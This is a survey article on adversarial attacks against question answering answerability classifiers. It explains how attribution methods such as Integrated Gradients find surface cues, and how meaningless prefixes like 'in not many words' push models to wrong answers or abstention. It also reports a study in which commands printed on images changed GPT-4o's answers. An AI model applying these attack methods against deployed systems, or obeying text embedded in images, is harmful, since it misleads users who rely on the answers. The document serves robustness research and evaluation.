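# Adversarial attacks on question answering classifiers that exploit surface cues

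## Answerability classifiers and the measurement of word importance

Question answering systems answer questions using a source of information, such as a text passage, an image, a table or a knowledge base. Often the source does not contain the answer. A good system should then say that it cannot answer, which researchers call abstention. An answerability classifier is a model, or part of one, that judges whether a question can be answered from the source.

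Researchers train answerability classifiers on examples that people have labeled answerable or unanswerable, and the classifiers learn whatever patterns predict the label. Some of these patterns are surface cues, features of the text that correlate with the label in the data but do not determine it, such as a particular word, a punctuation mark or the number of words that the question and passage share. A classifier that relies on a surface cue can do well on test questions from the same collection and still fail when someone changes the cue. In an adversarial attack, the attacker deliberately makes such a change to the question or passage so that the classifier gets the label wrong, though a human reader would have no difficulty with the edited version. Knowing beforehand which words most affect the prediction helps the attacker a good deal, and this requires a measure of word importance,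 or attribution.

### Three forms of the judgement

The simplest design is a separate yes/no classifier. San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, built such classifiers for English, Finnish and Japanese. They joined each question to its passage and ran the text through BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a vector of numbers reflecting its context. A small three-layer network then converted the result into a probability that the passage held the answer. They trained only this network and kept BERT's parameters fixed, and accuracy on held-out data levelled off at about 80%. They intended the classifier as a filter in front of a second model that extracts the answer. If such a filter wrongly labels a question unanswerable, the second model never receives the question and can't correct the error.

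Other systems treat "unanswerable" as one class among several. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes the correct label as the answer where there is one and a special no-answer label where there is none. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) analyses an image question answering model that chooses among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, and a designer could add one more class to let such a model abstain. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) describes a classifier with only three classes, for questions with a short answer, questions that only a whole paragraph answers, and unanswerable questions. When there are many classes, an edit that lowers the probability of the right answer may produce a different, wrong answer without changing the model's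 judgement that the question is answerable.

The reading models that dominate the early attack literature work differently again. They answer by pointing at a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage, and they abstain when no span scores well enough. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model, has the standard scoring rule. The model's input is a special first token, then the question, then the passage. For the token at position *i* the model computes a vector $T_i$, and for the special first token a vector $C$. Training also produces a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is large when token *i* is a likely beginning of the answer, and $E \cdot T_j$ is large when token *j* is a likely end. A span from *i* to *j* scores the sum of the two. The special first token stands in for "no answer", so its score as both start and end is the no-answer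 score. The model gives an answer only if

$$\max_{j \ge i}\,(S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j) \;>\; S \cdot C + E \cdot C + \tau$$

and otherwise abstains. The threshold $\tau$ is a constant that the developers tune on held-out questions. An earlier system, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), already had a learned threshold that the best span must beat. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, found most extractive models still trained on the first-token convention, which they proposed to replace.

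The verdict depends only on the gap between the best span's score and the no-answer score. If these are 6.0 and 5.2 and the threshold $\tau$ is zero, the model answers. If an added phrase raises the no-answer score by 1 and changes nothing else, the model abstains, even though the correct span still ranks above every other span. An attacker can therefore make the model abstain without lowering the correct span's rank.

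Developers choose $\tau$ to maximise F1, the usual score for these systems, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains). Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, prefer it to exact matching because it gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "King Charles III" and the model returns "Charles III", precision is 100%, recall is about 67% and F1 is 80. On an unanswerable question, F1 is 100 if the model abstains and 0 if it gives any answer.

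### Where SQuAD 2.0 got its unanswerable questions

Many of these reading models learned to abstain by training on a single dataset, SQuAD 2.0. The original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, pairs over 100,000 questions with Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answers. A model could therefore do well by picking the span most closely related to the question, without checking that the span answered it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to create SQuAD 2.0.

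Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, each received a whole article. For every paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For instance, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 whaling treaty and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, with the eagle act as the plausible wrong answer. Workers also saw the paragraph's existing answerable questions as inspiration, which encouraged them to write questions that looked similar.

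These conditions were meant to block shortcuts. If the new questions had strayed from the paragraph's topic, a system could have detected them by their low word overlap with the paragraph. If a question had asked for a company and the paragraph named none, a system could have detected it by matching answer types. The precautions worked rather well by the standard of 2018. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for humans, and a system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9. On the development questions, the same architecture scored 67.6 with the human-written unanswerable questions, but 83.0 and 89.6 when the researchers generated the unanswerable questions automatically by two methods.

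Still, the procedure tends to produce another kind of surface cue. A worker with about seven minutes for a paragraph and a set of answerable questions on the screen can save effort by slightly altering one of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that half relied on a small change of wording: 21 had a swapped name, number or date, 20 had an antonym, and 9 had a negation added or removed. Another 7 turned out to be answerable. Repeated over tens of thousands of questions, such habits create statistical patterns in the data.

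Sen and Saffari found that about a third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, but the share is 85% among those containing "n't" and 89% among those containing "never". In four other datasets, the corresponding figures range from 6% to 48%. Sen and Saffari then negated every test question, turning "Who was" into "Who wasn't", and counted how often BERT models still returned the original answer. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3% of the time, while models trained on the other four datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time, relative to their normal scores. A model that handled negation properly would also have dropped the original answer, so this result alone doesn't show that the SQuAD 2.0 model relied on a surface cue. But the lopsided counts in the training data make it more likely that the model learned to treat negation words as a sign that a question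 is unanswerable, which is also Sen and Saffari's interpretation.

Word overlap also remained a cue. Sen and Saffari measured it as the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage. As this share rose, more of their models got the answerable questions right and fewer got the unanswerable ones right. *Know What You Don't Know* had asked for relevant questions so that word overlap would not separate the two groups, but a model can evidently still use overlap as a reason to answer.

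The wording of a question in SQuAD 2.0 often does not reveal whether it is unanswerable. Asai and Choi trained a BERT classifier on the question alone, without any passage, and it reached 63.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They found this surprisingly low, since the same kind of classifier reached 72.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 70.2% on TyDi QA, whose questions come from people who did not know the answers. However, always choosing the more common label already yields 58.9% and 58.2% on those two datasets, so the gain from seeing the question is between 12 and 14 points in all three. SQuAD 2.0 differs more in the effect of adding the passage, which took a strong reading model to 94.1%. Much of the usable signal, legitimate or not, therefore lies in how question and passage fit together. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), drawing on a 2019 analysis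 by Mark Yatskar, lists false premises and "entity salad", a jumble of names, among the marks of these questions. Asai and Choi also noted that several models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by January 2021, so a high score on it has long been compatible with dependence on cues.

### Oversensitivity, undersensitivity and the direction of a flip

A classifier is oversensitive if an edit changes its prediction but not the correct answer. For example, it might answer "Who is the mayor?" but abstain on "Who's the mayor?". A classifier is undersensitive if its prediction stays the same after an edit that changes or removes the correct answer. In an example from Welbl and colleagues, "Las Vegas" replaces "Italy" in "Who patronized the monks in Italy?", and an undersensitive model returns the same name as before.

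Papers differ somewhat in how they use these terms. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended a misleading sentence to a passage and found that models took their answer from it. They called this weakness "overstability", because the model treats a sentence that shares words with the question as if it answered the question. Under the definitions above, the same failure is oversensitivity, because the prediction changes while the correct answer does not. Both descriptions are accurate, since Jia and Liang's term refers to how the model compares two sentences, while the definitions here refer only to the model's inputs and outputs.

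An oversensitive answerability classifier can wrongly change its prediction in two directions. It can switch from "answerable" to "unanswerable" on an answerable question, so the user misses an available answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* that adding distracting sentences to passages often made models trained on SQuAD 2.0 switch from a correct answer to no answer. The classifier can also switch from "unanswerable" to "answerable" on an unanswerable question, so the user receives an answer that the source does not support. Undersensitivity can also lead to an unsupported answer, when the classifier keeps its originally correct prediction of "answerable" after an edit removes the answer.

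### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the attribution method behind several of these attacks. Integrated Gradients compares the real input with a baseline input, an uninformative one such as an empty question, and divides the difference in the model's output among the input's features. For feature *i* the attribution is

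$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model output, for example the probability of "answerable", $x$ is the real input, and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The partial derivative is the rate at which $F$ changes at that point when only feature *i* changes. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature *i* from the baseline to the real input. A text model represents each word as a vector, so one applies the formula to every coordinate and adds up the results for the word.

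Integrating gradients along a path takes much more computation than finding the gradient at the real input alone, but it is useful because a confident model's output is often flat around that input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, which would give *x* no credit for a change that *x* alone produced. Integrating from the baseline includes the rise and gives *x* credit for it.

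The method also has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up exactly to the change in the prediction between baseline and input. In practice, a sum over steps along the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the attributions' total within 5% of that change, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Completeness also holds when $F$ is not a probability. For a BERT-type reading model, $F$ could be the gap between the best span's score and the no-answer score.

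A toy classifier with three input features, a period and two ordinary words, illustrates this. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The period has weight 2, each word has weight 0.5, and the bias is −1. The classifier adds the bias and the weights of the features present to get *z*, and the probability of "answerable" is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With all three features present, *z* is −1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the probability is 0.881. At the all-zero baseline, *z* is −1 and the probability is 0.269. The change to divide among the features is therefore 0.612.

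*z* rises evenly from −1 to 2 along the straight line. The period accounts for two thirds of that rise and each word for one sixth. Because the probability depends only on *z*, the attributions have the same proportions, with 0.408 for the period and 0.102 for each word. They sum to 0.612, the total change in probability, as completeness requires. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the real input would give 0.21, 0.05 and 0.05, which together make up only about half of that change, because the logistic curve has begun to flatten by *z* = 2.

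Replacing the period with a question mark, whose weight is −1, changes the total to −1 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1. The probability drops back to 0.269, and with a cut-off at 0.5 the label flips from "answerable" to "unanswerable". San Joaquin and Skubacz carried out a punctuation swap of this type on their trained classifier. In the toy case, the flip depends on both removing the period and adding the question mark. Deleting the period alone leaves the probability at exactly 0.5, the cut-off. Replacing one of the ordinary words with the question mark gives 0.622, and the label stays "answerable".

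Real models are harder to interpret than this, partly because attributions depend on the choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero word vectors because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Mudrakarta and colleagues emptied the question but kept the image, table or passage in place, so that only question words could receive attribution. Finding cues in the passage would require blanking the passage instead. An empty input may also not be neutral. When Sen and Saffari gave their SQuAD 2.0 model no question, it scored 49.5 F1, close to the score of about 50 that constant abstention would earn on those test questions. The model seems to treat an empty question as unanswerable. Attributions can then explain a change to "answerable", but when the real question is also unanswerable, there is little difference in output to attribute to its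 words. Mudrakarta and colleagues encountered the same general problem in their image model and excluded every case in which the top answer was the same with and without the question.

Answerability depends on how the question relates to the passage, so a date in the question may matter only because the passage has a different date. Integrated Gradients gives each word a single number, and its inventors acknowledge that it does not describe interactions between features. Other ways of dividing credit are also defensible. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the input with value 1, while a method from the economics of cost sharing splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". A high attribution is therefore best treated as a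 hypothesis to test by editing the text.

### From attributions to an attack

In the general method described by Mudrakarta and colleagues, the attacker computes attributions for many examples and collects the words that repeatedly rank near the top. A single example can mislead, but recurrence suggests that the model relies on a word more generally. Sundararajan and colleagues found such reliance in a network that classifies questions by answer type, which used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the image model, the recurring words included "what", "is", "there" and "how", which carry little information about what is being asked.

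The next step is an edit built from those words that leaves the correct answer alone. The attacker may remove a word that supports the current label, insert one that supports the opposite label, or do both at once as in the toy example. Mudrakarta and colleagues put content-free phrases, added words that do not change what is being asked, in front of questions; "in not many words" is one of theirs. Whether an edit really leaves the answer alone is for people to judge. Jia and Liang made this a formal requirement: a human must still regard the stated answer as correct for the edited input. They also tested it, and human F1 fell by only 3.4 points when they appended one approved sentence to each passage. (An attack on undersensitivity reverses the requirement, since there the edit must change or remove the answer while the prediction stays where it was.)

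The last step is to compare the attack with a control edit, because almost any addition does some harm. Sen and Saffari inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually", chosen at random without using attributions, before the main verb of each question, and the F1 of their SQuAD 2.0 model fell from 75.6 to 69.5. A six-point drop from an attack on that model would therefore be no evidence that the attack's words were special. Mudrakarta and colleagues controlled for this by also testing phrases made of low-attribution words, such as "tell me" and "answer this". Only the damage beyond that of the control can be attributed to the choice of words, and the comparison is cleanest when the two edits have the same length and position.

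## Adding meaningless phrases made of high-importance words

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to attack one model that answers questions about images and another that answers questions about tables. Neither model could abstain, so the results measure lost accuracy and are only indirect evidence about answerability. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, added the same kind of phrase to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The image models in that study could reply "unanswerable", so one can count how often a phrase turns an answer into an abstention.

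### Deleting all but the important words

The image model, which Vahid Kazemi and Ali Elqursh published in 2017, processes the question with a recurrent network, uses the result to weight regions of the image, and assigns a probability to each of 3,000 possible answers. It correctly answered 61.1% of the validation questions in VQA 1.0, a visual question answering dataset with about 614,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about ordinary photographs. The best system of the time scored 66.7%.

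Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions with Integrated Gradients and found that very few words in a question had much influence on the model's answer. The model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but it relied mainly on words such as "how" and "bricks". It also answered "very" to "how spherical are the white bricks" and "how fast are the bricks speaking".

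They then measured this reliance over the whole validation set. They ranked the words in the vocabulary by how often each was among a question's most attributed words. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and recorded the accuracy as the number of words kept grew from 0 to 5,305. With only one word kept, "color", accuracy was already more than half of the original 61.1%. In that case, "what color is the cat?" becomes "color", and "how many dogs are there?" becomes an empty question.

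The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the model does quite well without a question. On empty questions it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, getting about 27% of questions right by guessing a likely answer from the image. Reading the questions therefore adds about 34 percentage points. Half the original accuracy is 30.6%, so if the score was only slightly above half, "color" added three or four of those points. The test is better evidence of how much the model relied on the image than of any special effect of one word.

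The next five words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses such words to determine the type of answer, such as a number or a color, and then uses the image to choose among the few answers of that type. In another test that supports this, they replaced the subject of each question that the model had answered correctly with an unrelated noun that consistently received low attribution, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten such nouns, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions. Most of the edited questions no longer made sense, so the model was undersensitive to the change.

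### Prefixes on image questions

If generic words determine the answer type, adding more of them might change it. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three prefixes by hand from high-importance generic words and put each in front of every validation question. Accuracy fell to 35.5% with "in not a lot of words", 32.5% with "in not many words" and 31.7% with "what is the answer to". The last figure is less than five points above the score on empty questions, so the phrase removed most of the accuracy the model had gained from the question.

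Accuracy fell to 19% with all three phrases combined, which Mudrakarta and colleagues call the union of the attacks. No single phrase lowered it that far. They do not define "union", but their figures fit its usual meaning, which is that a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three phrases. For example, if one phrase makes the model fail on questions 1 to 4 out of ten, and another makes it fail on questions 3 to 6, accuracy is 60% under either phrase and 40% under the union. The 19% figure is therefore the model's accuracy against an attacker who can try every phrase on each question and use whichever works.

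Union accuracy can only fall as phrases are added, even if each phrase is mostly harmless and causes errors on only a few questions. It should therefore be compared with the union accuracy for the same number of control phrases. The three controls, made of words with low attribution, were "tell me" (51.3%), "answer this" (55.7%) and "answer this for me" (49.8%). Their union accuracy was 46.9%, a drop of 14 points, compared with a drop of 42 points for phrases made of important words. About a third of the drop therefore also occurred when the added words were unimportant.

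The controls also broke mostly the same questions, since their union is only 2.9 points below the most harmful control. Perhaps the model was nearly undecided on these questions anyway. The union of the attack phrases is 12.7 points below the most harmful single phrase, so the phrases broke partly different questions, as one would expect if each phrase pushed the model towards its own kind of wrong answer.

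The comparison is flawed because the attack phrases are four to six words long, while two of the controls have only two words. Longer additions might do more harm whatever words they contain. However, "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and stand in the same position, and accuracy was 32.5% with the first and 49.8% with the second. This 17-point gap is good evidence that the choice of words mattered for this model, though it rests on one pair of phrases. Mudrakarta and colleagues do not report how many candidate phrases they tried, and they relied on their own judgement that the phrases did not change the questions' meaning.

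### Trigger words in table questions

The effect of a stray word is easier to trace in the table model, Neural Programmer, because the model converts a question into a four-step program and runs it on the table. Each step consists of an operator and a table column. To find who had the lowest score, the model can use two "reset" steps that leave all rows available, then "min" on the score column, then "print" on the name column. It answered 33.5% of validation questions correctly on WikiTableQuestions, a set of about 22,000 questions on Wikipedia tables.

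Here the attributions explain which operators the model chooses, so Mudrakarta and colleagues could list the words that trigger each operator. Many of these triggers are sensible, such as "least" for "min" and "largest" for "max", but others are irrelevant. For example, "not" triggers "next", "last" and "min", and "same" triggers "next". The researchers built phrases from the irrelevant triggers and added them before or after the question.

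| Added phrase | Accuracy as prefix | Accuracy as suffix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The model answered 3.3% of questions correctly under the union of the four attack phrases, and 27.1% under the union of the two controls. This comparison favours the attack because it uses more phrases. But Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that the first two attack phrases alone reduce accuracy to 5.6%, and these match the controls in number, though not in length. Individually, every attack phrase also did more harm in either position than any control. An added word that changes one operator in a program may well make it print the wrong cell, even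 when the other three steps are right.

Accuracy also fell, to 28.5%, when Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted unimportant words from the questions. They made the list of words by hand, and it included "a", "at" and "the". In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator "next", and without it the model chose another operator and gave a wrong answer. People often leave these words out when they type a search query.

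Neural Programmer also relied on cues in the table. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose the operator "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. Accuracy was 23% on a version of the dataset with tables altered to test this reliance on row order. Given an empty question, the model still produced a default program from the table alone, and on average 36.9% of the operators it chose for real questions matched that program. For tables with columns such as "gold", "silver" and "nation", the default program skipped the last row. This helps when the last row holds totals, as it often does in medal tables, but not otherwise.

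### Photographs by blind people

An answerability classifier would help people who cannot check whether a photograph shows the right thing. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from a phone application that let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and receive an answer from a person. They kept 31,173 questions after removing private and offensive material. Ten crowdworkers answered each question, with instructions to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these two responses.

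The questions differ from those that crowdworkers type. Some begin with "Hi", "Okay" or "Please", and some are missing their first words because the recording started late. The median length is five words, and the most common question is "What is this?". Adding a four-word prefix therefore nearly doubles the length of a typical question.

Halbe wanted to know which content-free words matter to a model, but judged VizWiz too small for that. He instead computed word attributions for a different model, Counter, on the 214,354 validation questions of VQA v2. The words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently received high attribution. He combined these and other generic words into phrases that a user might plausibly say, and tried them on two models trained on VizWiz. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. The other, Q+I+A, was trained from scratch and has the Kazemi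 and Elqursh architecture that Mudrakarta and colleagues had attacked.

Without any added phrase, Pythia scored 53% and declared the question unanswerable or the image unsuitable in 58% of cases. The strongest prefix joined two of the 2018 phrases, "in not many words" followed by "what is the answer to". With it, Pythia declared 97.06% of the questions unanswerable and its accuracy fell to 38.16%. On empty questions it scored 35.43%. The 38.16% comes from adding the same string to every question, not from a union of results over several phrases, so it should not be compared with the 19% from 2018.

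Several of the prefixes appear in both studies, which allows a comparison:

| Prefix | 2018 image model on VQA 1.0: accuracy | Pythia on VizWiz: accuracy | Pythia: "unanswerable" | Q+I+A on VizWiz: accuracy | Q+I+A: "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.1% | 53% | 58% | 48.8% | not reported |
| answer this for me | 49.8% | 46.27% | 82.66% | 45.90% | 79.8% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% | 44.66% | 85.15% | not reported | not reported |
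| what is the answer to | 31.7% | 43.46% | 86.10% | 44.72% | 80.6% |
| in not many words | 32.5% | 42.29% | 91.3% | 44.50% | 81.4% |
| (empty question) | about 27% | 35.43% | not reported | 38.35% | not reported |

### How the label balance shapes the numbers

The make-up of VizWiz partly explains Pythia's results. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering*, give label counts for a release with the same number of questions as the one Halbe used. In that release, 27% of the training questions and 32% of the 4,319 validation questions are unanswerable. Pythia abstained on 58% of clean questions, so even if it recognised every unanswerable one, it must have wrongly abstained on at least 26% of all questions, or 38% of the answerable ones. By the same calculation, it wrongly abstained on at least 95% of the answerable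 questions under the strongest prefix.

Training on this data can bias a model toward "unanswerable" because that is a very common answer, while the real answers are spread over tens of thousands of different strings. Gurari and colleagues trained three models on VizWiz alone, and all were right on about 80% of the unanswerable questions but only about 27% of questions whose answer was something other than yes, no or a number. Suppose such a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.40 and "unanswerable" 0.35. Added words that slightly lower the probability of "yellow" can change the reply to "unanswerable", even if they have nothing to do with answerability. The image model of 2018 had no "unanswerable" class, so a disturbed prediction had to become some other answer. In one of Halbe's examples from the Counter model, adding "in not many words" to a question about the color of a fruit changed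 the answer from "yellow" to "1", and the attributions traced the change to the word "many".

The label balance also limits how far this attack can lower accuracy. The scoring rule gives a reply full credit if at least three of the ten workers gave the same answer, and partial credit for fewer. A model that always replied "unanswerable" would thus earn credit on the third of the questions that are unanswerable, and on some others where a few workers gave that reply. Under the strongest prefix, Pythia gave some other reply to fewer than 3% of the questions, so at least 35 of its 38 points must have come from abstaining. Its accuracy fell from 53% to 38%, a moderate drop compared with those of 2018, even though it had almost entirely stopped answering. The number of "unanswerable" replies is therefore a better measure of this attack, and would be better still if Halbe had counted them separately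 for answerable questions.

### The chosen words or any added words

Halbe attributes the effect to important words, but his study has no control phrases. The nearest substitute is "answer this for me", which was used as a control in 2018. On Pythia, it raised the share of "unanswerable" replies from 58% to 82.66%, or about 25 points. The attack phrase "in not many words", which is the same length, raised it by 33 points. The supposedly weak phrase therefore had about three quarters of the attack phrase's effect. In 2018, it reduced accuracy by 40% as much as the same attack phrase did.

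This would suggest that any unfamiliar addition makes Pythia abstain, with the choice of words having a small additional effect. But "answer this for me" may not have been a control in 2020. "This" is one of the five words that consistently received high attribution in Halbe's analysis, and he shows an example in which "answer" drove a change in the prediction. The two studies computed attributions on different models and datasets, and a word can be unimportant in one and important in the other. Halbe's other mild phrases, "guide me on this" and "describe this for me", also contain "this". None of the phrases he tried consists of words known to be unimportant, so his results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

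The Q+I+A model gives stronger evidence against the importance of word choice. It has the same architecture as in 2018 and was tested with the same two four-word prefixes. Accuracy with the two prefixes differed by 17 points on VQA 1.0 but differs by 1.4 points on VizWiz, where the shares of "unanswerable" replies are also nearly equal, at 79.8% and 81.4%. VizWiz accuracy has a floor, which narrows the accuracy gap but not the gap in "unanswerable" replies. Training on VizWiz seems to have made the model so ready to abstain that almost any added phrase could make it do so, and the words that mattered most to a model trained on VQA v2 seem to have had no special effect.

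Halbe writes that prefixes are more effective than suffixes because they put words like "what" and "how" at the start of the question. This holds for Pythia, where 82.66% of replies were "unanswerable" with "answer this for me" as a prefix, compared with 75.19% as a suffix. The reverse is true for Q+I+A, with 79.8% for the prefix and 89.7% for the suffix. The most effective suffix for Q+I+A combined "answer this for me" with "in not many words" and reduced accuracy to 38.44%, within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy on empty questions.

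A proper test would add the same number of random words and, separately, greetings that VizWiz users say, such as "Hi" or "Okay". If the greetings did no harm and the random words did as much harm as "in not many words", unfamiliarity would be the cause.

Halbe also reports three tests that he thinks Pythia passed. When he replaced words in a question with low-attribution words that changed its meaning, Pythia mostly answered "unanswerable". When he deleted about half of a question's words, 72% of the answers were "unanswerable". In the third test, he asked about objects that occur in the training questions but nowhere in the validation set, for example "which country's flag is this?" when no picture has a flag. Pythia answered "unanswerable" to over 90% of these absurd questions.

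These are the right replies to most such questions, unlike those of the 2018 image model, which kept its answer three times out of four when the subject of the question changed. Still, a model that abstains whenever a question looks odd would pass all three tests. Pythia abstained on 58% of ordinary questions, on over 90% of absurd ones and on 91.3% of ordinary ones that began "in not many words". The tests show that Pythia was not undersensitive, but the prefix attack shows that it responded to a harmless phrase about as strongly as to a missing flag.

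Gurari and colleagues tested how well the question and the image predict whether a VizWiz question can be answered. They trained classifiers on the question alone, the image alone, or both, and measured average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks unanswerable cases above the others (1 is perfect). The question alone gave 0.49, the image alone 0.64, and both together 0.717. Blur, bad light and a finger over the lens make many questions unanswerable whatever their wording. A classifier that used this visual evidence well should hardly change its prediction for a clear photograph because of four extra words.

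### Reworded prompts for vision-language models

Questions about images are now mostly answered by vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images and reply in free text. They were not trained to choose from a fixed list of answers with a large "unanswerable" class, so there is no reason to expect their results to match Pythia's.

Harmless changes of wording still affect the answers of vision language models, though less than in 2018. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had models insert unneeded details into 1,000 questions from VQA v2, such as the shape of a dessert or where a woman was standing. They used human answers to check that the details left the correct answer unchanged. On yes/no and number questions, the effect on the accuracy of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5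 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from a gain of 0.26% to a loss of 13.07%. In 2018, a single prefix had cut accuracy by nearly half. The comparison is loose, because the added details describe the picture and were not chosen for their high attributions. An attacker who chose details that way might do more damage.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, instead rephrased whole questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?". On a benchmark of simple questions about natural photographs, it gave the same answer under every rephrasing for more than 60% of the questions. The rest count as unstable even if only one rephrasing changed the answer, and counting this way can give a much higher rate than averaging over the changes tested.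 In another of their tests, they printed short commands in red across 560 images, including an order to answer "I don't know". The average command changed GPT-4o's answer 34% of the time, but at least one command changed it for 92% of the images.

Neither study included unanswerable questions as such. Studies that do include them have varied the model's instructions, which are meaningful, unlike "in not many words". None of the studies below tests meaningless phrases chosen by attribution against controls, but they do show how much the prompt affects how often a model abstains when the image and question stay the same.

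The effects were hard to predict for models from 2023 and 2024. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) let models decline multiple-choice questions through either an added option, such as "None of the above", or an added instruction. The option worked better for LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, but the larger LLaVA-NeXT models did not choose it even when it was correct. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models with a prompt telling them to mark a question as unanswerable only when appropriate. LLaVA marked 96.7% of the unanswerable questions this way, but also almost all of the answerable ones. As with Pythia, a high abstention rate is hard to interpret without the rate on answerable questions.

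Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested more recent models. They altered university-level image questions so that the evidence was missing, obscured or contradictory, and kept about as many answerable ones. Under a standard clause that allowed models to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A stronger clause, which described consequences for wrong answers, raised these rates to 41.7% and 37.2%. The rate for Qwen 2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters rose less, from 4.0% to 18.2%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 68.3% to 61.8% for GPT-5. Unlike Pythia, these models therefore did not abstain indiscriminately.

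Asking for a confidence rating, without mentioning consequences, had a similar effect. When Madhusudhan and colleagues kept the standard clause and asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it abstained on 39.0% of the unanswerable questions instead of 4.9%. Its accuracy on the answerable ones was 62.8%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning under the same clause left the abstention rate almost unchanged at 4.8%.

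He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested models on 300 questions about images. Half of the questions were unanswerable, and He and Chen had filtered the set so that the wording alone would not reveal which ones. When given only the image and the question, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions. When asked whether each question was answerable, yes or no, they recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. For three closed models the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%. However, the closed models judged only 68.4% of the answerable questions to be answerable, although they had answered 98.0% of them when given only the image and the question.

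They also found the direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations that best separates answerable from unanswerable questions when the model is judging answerability. When the model was simply answering, activations along that direction still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 for judging. The information needed to abstain was therefore present under both prompts, and the wording affected whether the model used it. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) made LLaVA 1.6 abstain more appropriately without changing the prompt, by strengthening internal features linked to abstention and weakening those linked to answering. This worked well when the image and question did not match but less well when the correct option was missing from a list, so abstention does not seem to depend on one internal signal.

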